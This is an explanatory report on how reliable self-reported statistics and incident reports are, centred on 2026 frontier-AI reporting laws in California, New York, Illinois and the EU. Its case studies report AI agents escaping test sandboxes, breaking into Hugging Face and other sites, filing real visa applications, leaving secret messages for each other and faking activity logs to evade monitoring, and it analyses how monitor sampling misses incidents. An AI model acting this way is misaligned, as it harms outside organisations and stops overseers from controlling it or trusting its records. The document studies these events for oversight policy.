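# How reliable are self-reported statistics and capability reports to regulators?

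## What developers must report and what makes a report reliable

A self-report is information that a regulated organisation gives a government or an international body about itself. Employers count their workers' injuries, fishing crews log their catch and banks estimate their risk of loss, and public agencies base statistics and decisions on these figures. Since January 2026, California has also required companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to report certain safety incidents to the state, and the larger ones to publish an account of each new model's risks. New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. Most of the filings are confidential, and California's first public summary is not due until January 2027, so most of what is known about how self-reports go wrong comes from fields with a longer history of self-reporting.

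Regulators rely on self-reports mainly because the reporter has the information. A factory inspector, for example, may learn about an injury only if someone reports it. The gap is wider with AI, because the developer holds the training logs, the internal test results and the record of what a model did on the company's own servers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. That approach shaped the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while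 government bodies check their claims.

The other reason is cost. A government that wanted its own figures would have to pay for specialists and computing power, and would still need access to the models. The Paypers (2026) reports that a new New York state centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will do a little of this work by evaluating advanced AI systems independently. Continuously measuring what every developer's models do inside the company would presumably cost much more.

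California so far has few ways to check what developers report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group advocates a stronger federal rule, but the statute supports its main point. SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no power to inspect the companies that send them.

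### Three kinds of self-report

A periodic return is a self-report due at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened. For example, many American employers send the federal safety agency an annual total of workplace injuries. An employer with no injuries still files, so someone attests to the zero, and the agency can see which employers haven't reported.

An incident report follows a particular event and usually has a deadline. CNA explained in September 2026 that US securities rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The absence of a report is much harder to interpret here, because there may have been no incident, nobody may have noticed one, or the company may have decided it was immaterial.

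A capability report is a developer's account of what its AI model can do and what risks follow, with test results as evidence. The usual example is the system card, which developers publish alongside a new model. A capability report is similar to the fuel-economy figure that a carmaker gets from its own laboratory. Unlike an injury count, it depends on the quality of the measurement. If a model fails a test of hacking skill, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have failed to bring it out.

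SB 53 requires all three kinds of report. Developers must file incident reports, publish a "transparency report" with each new model, and every three months send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Internal use means the company's own use of its models, for instance to write code or run experiments. The summaries are filed on a regular schedule, like an injury log, but unusually for a periodic return they contain risk assessments. The duty covers "any assessment", so on a literal reading a developer that assessed nothing in a quarter would have nothing to summarise, although the law separately requires large developers to publish how they assess this risk.

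### Complete, accurate, consistent, on time

How useful a report is to a regulator depends on four qualities. Completeness is the share of reportable events or items that appear in the reports. An event is reportable if it meets the legal definition that triggers a duty to report. Accuracy is how close the reported values are to the true ones. Consistency is whether different reporters, or one reporter over time, would describe the same facts in the same way. Timeliness is how soon after an event the regulator learns of it.

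A developer's reports can be accurate, consistent and timely but still incomplete. Suppose the law required a hypothetical developer to report every episode in which one of its models got outside the network it was supposed to stay in. Ten such episodes happen in a year. Staff shut the model out after one hour in six of them and after eleven hours in the other four. The developer's reports all give the correct date and duration, use the same definitions, and reach the regulator within two days of the episode, but they cover only the six short episodes.

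The company reported 60% of the episodes, but its filings account for only 12% of the hours they lasted. Together the ten episodes lasted 50 hours (6 × 1 + 4 × 11), and the six reported ones lasted 6. The average episode lasted five hours, while the average reported episode lasted one. Because each of the six reports is correct, nobody could detect the gap from the reports alone. Finding it requires a list of episodes that did not come from the company's filings.

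The same ten episodes can produce the other failures too. If the company files all ten reports promptly but times each episode from when staff noticed it, the reports are complete but inaccurate because the durations are too short. Or the durations may be right, but one office writes "loss of control" where another writes "network fault" for the same sort of episode. If no definition settles which is correct, nobody can count either category. If ten flawless reports arrive together the following spring, the regulator learns what happened during the year, but too late to warn anyone.

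The company in this example has not lied. The four long episodes may have run on a contractor's machines that its monitoring did not cover. A report's reliability is how closely it matches what happened, which is separate from the reporter's honesty, meaning whether they believe what they wrote and have held nothing back. An honest reporter can file an unreliable report, and a dishonest one can file a reliable report. Suppose a second company has the same ten episodes, finds all of them, and deliberately leaves out one of the long ones. Its nine reports cover 90% of the episodes and 39 of the 50 hours. By those numbers, its return is better than the honest company's, though a regulator who knew the facts might reasonably worry more about what it will conceal next year.

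SB 53 similarly bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption seems fair, since nobody could safely publish a risk assessment if every error brought a fine. The ban therefore covers lying and carelessness but does not reduce honest measurement error.

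### The AI reporting laws in December 2026

The three American laws are similar. Each applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each requires reports of a "critical safety incident", which the three texts define in nearly the same words and mostly limit to events involving death, injury or large-scale harm. For New York, this section uses the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the amended form that Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes as the final version. For Illinois, it takes the details of the summaries and the state's yearly report from the engrossed bill (the text as it left the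 first chamber) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties in the law as signed, and Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* confirms its incident deadlines.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These companies must evaluate their models and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't define that phrase in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines: two days for a serious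 and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each covered model by the time it goes on the market.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | By when | Highest penalty | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
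| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; summaries from large ones only | Incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Incidents: 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. Summaries: every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Transparency reports; safety frameworks; yearly anonymised incident data from January 2027 |
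| New York RAISE Act | As California | As California, plus a registration statement | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours. Summaries: 30 days after each quarter | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only; $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration | As California, with the yearly report from 2028; list of registered developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As California | Emergency Management Agency; incidents also to the Attorney General | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours. Summaries: every three months, or on an agreed schedule | $1 million, then $3 million | As California, with frameworks from 2028 and the yearly report from 2029; redacted audit reports |
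| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents; model reports under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to manage risk |

Under the American laws, developers make 24-hour disclosures to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, so the agency listed in the table may not be the first to receive them.

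A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California. California and New York require every frontier developer to report incidents, but the clause that sets the fines applies only to large ones. This gap may affect few companies, but a start-up with ample investment and little revenue could train a model above the threshold, fail to report an incident, and face no civil penalty under that clause.

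The reporting deadlines in these laws run from when the developer learns of an incident, not from when it happens. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover the incident. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. A guide in the National Law Review (2026) therefore warns companies not to assume that they can wait for an investigation to finish. If an incident happens on 1 March and a Californian developer discovers it on 1 June, a report on 10 June meets the deadline, even though it reaches the state 101 days after the incident.

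The quarterly summaries are slower by design. New York's current guidance gives developers 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so an assessment from early January might not reach the state until the end of April. A developer needs the New York office's agreement to follow a different schedule. In California, the developer specifies its own "reasonable schedule" and informs the Office of Emergency Services in writing.

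The laws do little to ensure that reports are accurate. A Californian incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. It does not have to include logs or other evidence. In both California and New York, a developer that later learns more "may" file an amended report, so a first account written within three days, when the company is likely to know least, can lawfully remain uncorrected. One provision does help later investigators by requiring a developer that blacks out part of a document it publishes to keep the full version for five years.

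In the preamble to its bill, the California Legislature found that developers' voluntary disclosures were not all "consistent and sufficient" and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, according to a California Assembly analysis, and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. In their transparency reports, developers below the revenue threshold only have to give their website and a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the results, and a system card counts as compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill adds a requirement that these summaries be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model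 claims". That would make them easier to collect, but the results might still not be comparable, because developers could run different tests.

Completeness has the weakest support, perhaps unavoidably, because a state cannot list incidents it has not heard about. Members of the public can also report incidents, and in California they use the same portal as developers, according to the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Employees who work on these risks can go to the Attorney General with legal protection against retaliation. Either route could reveal an incident that a developer left out, though outsiders are unlikely to see much of what happens inside a company's systems.

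Outside researchers will find it hard to judge any of this from the published material. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. The public gets an anonymised, aggregated yearly report that leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Because there are only a few large developers, readers might be able to identify the company behind each incident from a detailed table, so the published figures may have to be quite coarse.

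### What binds developers now

As of December 2026, both California's SB 53 (since January 2026) and Article 55 of the EU AI Act (since August 2025) are in force. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to fine companies that breach Article 55. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must still comply with Article 55 by other means.

New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York has opened its registration portal, and its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 7 July. Latham & Watkins notes that some of the bill's obligations don't begin until 2028, including a yearly independent audit that neither of the other two states requires.

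Developers have no general federal duty to report, although something like one existed for a while. In January 2024, the Commerce Department began collecting safety test results from some developers before release, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). It did so under an executive order by President Biden and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on economic controls. A spokesperson would not say which companies had to comply. The government has since rescinded the order. Members of Congress have introduced a bill to require reports of dangerous model behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. CNA noted in September 2026 that a company that discovers such behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there was no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

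The White House has since asked for more than the law requires. President Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, and that month it demanded that AI companies disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Anadolu Agency account of reporting by Axios, says the task force considers this a national security duty rather than a voluntary matter. The article mentions no means of monitoring compliance and no sanctions. The demand was a response to 20 visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted to the State Department's website during testing, 19 in August and one in May. Anthropic informed the department, which processed none of them.

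A White House demand carries weight with companies that want the government's goodwill, but it is hard to call it a legal duty while the task force is still considering whether to recommend one. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that mandatory reporting is among the options and that the recommendations are due within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. The accord that leading developers signed at the White House in late September is also voluntary, though Trump called its principles "morally binding".

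Australia is at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2026 its government said it would legislate to make frontier AI companies notify it of incidents "rapidly", allow independent evaluation of their models and answer to a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft bill yet, and that the announcement does not specify which companies would be covered, what counts as an incident, how fast "rapidly" is or how large the "significant penalties" would be. On the same day the government accepted the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government health website. One recommendation is to explore legal protections for companies that report incidents, vulnerabilities and near misses (events that could have caused a reportable harm but did not).

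## Which events the law counts as reportable

A developer that files no incident reports may still have had serious incidents. If those incidents fall outside the legal definition, the developer did not have to report them, and only a better definition can close this coverage gap. If the definition covers them, the developer has broken the rules by under-reporting, and the remedy is to detect and penalise the violation.

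Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had noted that Google DeepMind and Meta had revealed no cases of models escaping containment, and warned that this didn't mean there had been none. By October both companies had disclosed incidents. One was a breach by Google's Gemini model in May, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Incident reports to California are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether the state heard about any of these events earlier.

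### California's definition

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and a developer must report any event that fits one of them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text.

The first category of reportable event is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, if this "results in death or bodily injury". The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would therefore not have to report it under this category unless someone was killed or injured.

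The second kind of reportable event is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. This most naturally means that harm on this scale must actually have happened.

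The third category of reportable event is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The statute doesn't define loss of control. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, late amendments to the bill added the requirement of death or bodily injury to this category and to the one on model weights. Before that, loss of control would have been reportable even if the model did no damage.

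Only the fourth type of reportable event requires no harm. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows that catastrophic risk has "materially increased", and it doesn't count if it happens during a test "designed to elicit" such deception.

The exclusion for evaluations appears only in this fourth limb, and a California Assembly analysis of the bill sets out the definition the same way. Press accounts have stated the exclusion too broadly. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running" when its models escaped, and Mission Local described the duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. But the third limb would still apply if a developer lost control of a model during a test and someone died as a result. The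 exclusion also covers only evaluations designed to bring out deception. That seems sensible, since a researcher who tests whether a model will trick its monitors shouldn't have to notify the state each time it does.

### The Hugging Face breach in California

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. According to OpenAI's account, reported by KQED, the models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials.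 Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Mission Local reports that 700 agents joined the attack.

Nobody has reported that the agents stole a frontier model's weights, which rules out the first limb. The second is nearly met, because the agents did two of the three things on its list when they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the reported harm was too small, with no deaths and no damage anywhere near $1 billion. OpenAI had also lost control of its models in any ordinary sense, but without an injury the third limb doesn't apply either. The breach began in an evaluation, but that makes no difference under any of the three limbs.

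The deception criterion is harder to dismiss. An outside investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds a lot like deceiving the developer to defeat its monitoring. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, and it is far from obvious that such a test is also "designed to elicit" deception of OpenAI itself, so the exclusion may not apply. The deception must also have demonstrated a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. One could argue that hundreds of agents coordinating a real attack clearly did so, or that the agents were after test answers with their usual safeguards turned off, which reveals little about the risk from the models in normal use.

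Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow was almost certainly right about the three categories that require harm. But he spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, and the faked logs make the fourth category a closer call than his answer suggests. The developer is also the first to decide whether its own model's deception has raised the risk "materially", and when in doubt it can conclude that it hasn't.

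Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

### The European definition

Article 3 of the EU AI Act also defines a serious incident by its results. An incident or malfunction of an AI system counts if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One victim is enough, and the Act sets no minimum value for property harm. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which aren't on the Act's list. An attack on another company's servers fits that category much more easily than it fits anything in SB 53.

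At the end of July, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about hacking incidents before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's incidents involved models that had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI thought it had a legal duty to report. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, describes the documents the two companies supplied as voluntary disclosures. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One possible reason for doubt is that the Act's duties apply to models a company places on the EU market, and at least one of the models that attacked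 Hugging Face was unreleased.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If agents escaped their sandbox and spent a week in the developer's own network without reaching the internet, the failure of control could be just as bad as in the Hugging Face breach, or worse. But nobody outside the company would have lost anything, and the episode would be hard to fit under any of the Act's four outcomes. If a model entered another company's systems and did only slight damage, someone would have to decide how much harm is "serious".

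Companies already have to guess which events they must report. Between 11 May and 2 July, 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems made 14,666 edits to DseWiki, a German site for software developers, and used it as a noticeboard. Some also tried to exploit the site's security flaws. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Commission has confirmed OpenAI sent it an incident report about this. But Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required one.

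In another case, the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but also notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI under-reported if the incident was serious enough; otherwise, the case belongs in the coverage gap. Outsiders can't tell which applies until the AI Office or a court settles what "serious" means.

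### The federal definition and the visa applications

On 16 October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published a definition of an "SI control incident" that doesn't depend on harm. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. The definition covers incidents in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the controls, security measures or policies (explicit or implicit) that their operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the agencies' examples, which include contacting outsiders without permission and making unauthorised payments.

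In slides from May 2026, NIST had proposed to separate attacks on AI systems from "AI-induced incidents", which it defined as harm resulting from an AI's use or failure. The October definition keeps the distinction between AI as the target and AI as the source, but drops the requirement of harm. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

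The Hugging Face breach fits this definition easily. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

The visa applications are a better test because they did so little damage. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. Anthropic's testing sent the department 20 visa applications, all incomplete. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts both batches in 2026. If PJ Media is right, most of the applications predate SB 53.

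SB 53 would not have covered these events even if it had been in force throughout. Nobody was hurt, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model was deceiving Anthropic. The European definition almost certainly doesn't cover them either. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident under the federal definition, because the model was supposed to work in a practice environment and crossed into a real one. Anthropic sometimes deliberately gives models live internet access in tests, so the model may have broken only an unstated limit on its task, but the definition covers unstated limits too.

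It remains unclear whether the applications were "significant" enough to be a control incident. Anthropic said the incidents it disclosed had minimal real-world impact, while the White House task force called them unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems. If the applications weren't significant enough, they could still be what the agencies call an "SI control near-miss", an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

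| Definition | Harm required | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophe, except for some deception | Not reportable, according to the state; the deception limb is arguable | Not reportable |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Reportable, according to Bastians and Herbosch; other experts dispute it | Almost certainly not |
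| Federal control incident | None | Covered | Probably covered |
| Federal control near miss | None | Too serious for this category | Covered if not "significant" |

The federal definition also has a gap, because it treats an action as instructed if an attacker caused it, for example through prompt injection (planting commands in text that a model will read). If someone had hidden a command on a web page that made the same model file the same 20 applications, this would not have been a control incident, although it might have counted as a cybersecurity incident. In his TechRadar article, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that this leaves out a threat that matters a great deal to the organisations affected. His company sells security services to such organisations, but he describes the definition correctly.

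The agencies' document is voluntary. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that it asks organisations to meet their existing legal duties and then, if they are willing, to share information on control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. This may change. Hoefer reports that the White House task force has put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

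### Whether near misses should count

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The brief notes that several jurisdictions already required incident reports, but the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies the agents had breached and the developers' announcements.

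Aviation provides the classic argument for counting near misses. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a ridge on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines. In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential accounts of such events from pilots, controllers and others.

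AI developers may already have missed a similar opportunity. The day before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. According to KQED, that sandbox's only outside link was also a service for fetching software packages. It isn't clear whether both escapes used the same flaw, but any developer with a similar setup would have wanted to hear about the first one quickly. SB 53 required OpenAI to report either escape only if it met the law's deception criterion.

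The other part of GovAI's proposal, to name training, evaluation and internal use in the law, would probably change less in California than it appears to. SB 53's definition isn't limited to released models, so it doesn't exclude the Hugging Face breach or the visa applications just because they happened in testing. The reporting form must also ask whether an incident was associated with internal use, according to Counsel Stack, a legal database, although the Legislature described incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment. The main obstacle is the requirement of death, injury or catastrophe. A law that named every stage of development but kept this requirement would still not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Naming the stages could matter more in Europe, where experts disagree about whether the Act applies.

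The main argument against wider definitions is that they can bring in more reports than a regulator can investigate. Suppose an office has the staff to investigate 50 reports a year. Under a narrow definition, it receives 40 reports, of which 10 are serious, and investigates all 40. Under a wide definition, it receives 1,000, of which 20 are serious. If it picks 50 of those at random, it will investigate one serious report on average.

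American banks, casinos, securities firms and money transfer businesses must report transactions that they suspect of involving crime, and they filed roughly 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed its members and found that a median of 4% of their reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. That figure may understate how useful the reports are, because the group wants lighter rules and a report can help an investigator who never contacts the bank. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office found that most of the investigators it surveyed at six federal agencies had used the banks' reports in their work. The system is therefore still useful, though banks write a great many reports that probably lead nowhere.

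Experience in aviation suggests that a large number of reports is manageable if someone sorts them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and its analysts read all of them but process only some in full. Sorting reports costs money every year, and an AI office would also need staff who can recognise a dangerous failure from a short technical description.

For AI, the number of reports isn't yet a good reason to keep the definition of a reportable event as narrow as California's. TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and estimates that the true number is over 80. A small team could read that many. Including near misses would add more, perhaps far more, since a developer may run thousands of agents at once and each may test its limits many times a day. The total would also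 depend heavily on what counts as one event, since the DseWiki episode could be one report, 3,103 or 14,666.

Reporting also places a burden on developers. In their October document, the agencies ask developers to preserve model weights, environments and logs as far as an investigation requires, and to write up what happened. This is reasonable after a break-in at another company, but excessive every time an agent tries to get past an access restriction and gives up. A compromise would be to require prompt reports of control incidents that reach outsiders or defeat the developer's monitoring, and to collect near misses in a short periodic return. As with injury logs, developers would have to file the return even if they had nothing to report.

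California would need new legislation to do this. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year, not that of "critical safety incident". The Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal standard that is at least as strict as the state's, but each developer chooses whether to switch, and few are likely to volunteer for a wider duty. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

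## Events that were not noticed or were reported late

A wider definition of a reportable event helps only if the developer knows the event has happened. The deadlines in the American laws run from discovery, so if nobody at the developer notices a break-in, the regulator receives no report and the developer has broken no reporting rule.

The share of reportable events that reaches the regulator is therefore the product of two other shares:

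share reported = share detected × share of detected events reported

Suppose a developer has 40 reportable events in a year, detects 20 of them and reports 18. The regulator learns of 45% of the events (0.5 × 0.9). If heavy fines made the developer report everything it detected, the share would rise to 50%, the most possible without better monitoring. If the developer instead improved its monitoring enough to detect 32 events, and still reported 90% of those it detected, the share would reach 72%. Enforcement would help more than better monitoring if a developer detected nearly everything but reported only half of it. The regulator can't tell from the 18 reports which kind of developer it is dealing with.

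The events that a developer detects are also unlikely to be typical. Developers run so many agents that they may check only a sample of what the agents do. Suppose a monitor reviews a random 20% of runs, where a run is one agent's attempt at one task. It has a 20% chance of reviewing an incident that involves a single run, and an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of reviewing at least one run from an incident that involves ten. If it recognises the problem in only half of the relevant runs it reviews, its chances of detecting these incidents are 10% and 65%. Such sampling would probably find a swarm of agents fairly quickly, but would miss most incidents caused by one agent working alone.

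### Four dates

A reported incident has four dates: when it occurred, when the developer detected it, when the developer decided it was reportable, and when the developer notified the regulator. A long delay before detection suggests weak monitoring, while a long delay between detection and notification could come from a careful investigation, a slow legal department or reluctance to report.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, but doesn't define the word. Suppose staff find on 1 March that a model has deceived its monitors, and conclude on 20 March that this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which makes it reportable. If the 15 days run from the finding, the report is due on 16 March, before the developer has reached that conclusion, but if they run from the conclusion, it is due on 4 April.

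New York's wording leaves less room for this, because its 72 hours start once the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief. In the same example, the 72 hours would start on the day the evidence became strong enough, even if the developer put off its decision. The guide in the National Law Review advises companies to record when they learned relevant facts, who assessed those facts and when they decided whether to report.

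Those records would matter in California too. The statute requires a report to include the date of the incident but not the date of its discovery. The state can therefore see how old an incident was when the report arrived, but would have to ask the developer whether the report met the deadline.

### What the searches of 2026 found

Several of the incidents that became public in 2026 were discovered only because someone reviewed old records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the transcript review that had uncovered its models' three break-ins during hacking tests. The earliest incidents dated from April, according to PBS, so they had gone unreported for about three months. Two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they had not noticed the activity. Victims evidently cannot be relied on to give warning,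 at least when the intrusion is small.

The review also missed a case. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), an academic analysis of the year's incidents, counts four in which Claude models that had been told they had no internet access reached real systems during these exercises. The review covered only hacking tests, so it could not find problems in other kinds of test. When Anthropic published the results, one of its models had already sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during an unrelated exercise, which the company discovered two months later.

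The activity that led up to the Hugging Face breach began in May, about two months before the attack peaked, according to Fortune (2026). After the breach, OpenAI carried out its largest search, reviewing what Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and found an intrusion into an Australian government website. OpenAI has since said that it monitors more closely which tools its agents use and what they do with them, and that it gives much more scrutiny to their "chain of thought", the text in which a model reasons through a task.

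Outsiders with far fewer resources found other activity. In early September, within hours of Reuters' first report on the DseWiki agents, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing sites that the report hadn't mentioned, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents used. A volunteer group he belongs to says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

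The most careful outside work came from Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats. AI agents had been using the service to reach sites they couldn't open directly. On 6 March 2026, for example, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested the data normally, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally put a small program in a web address. From mid-April, the same technique appeared in thousands of requests.

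This moved the earliest known activity back by at least two months, since the previously reported incidents began in May. Cable and colleagues also found bursts of simpler requests in November 2025, some of them for historical theme park statistics, but were less confident that the same agents had made them. The latest similar activity was on 16 September, a week before they published.

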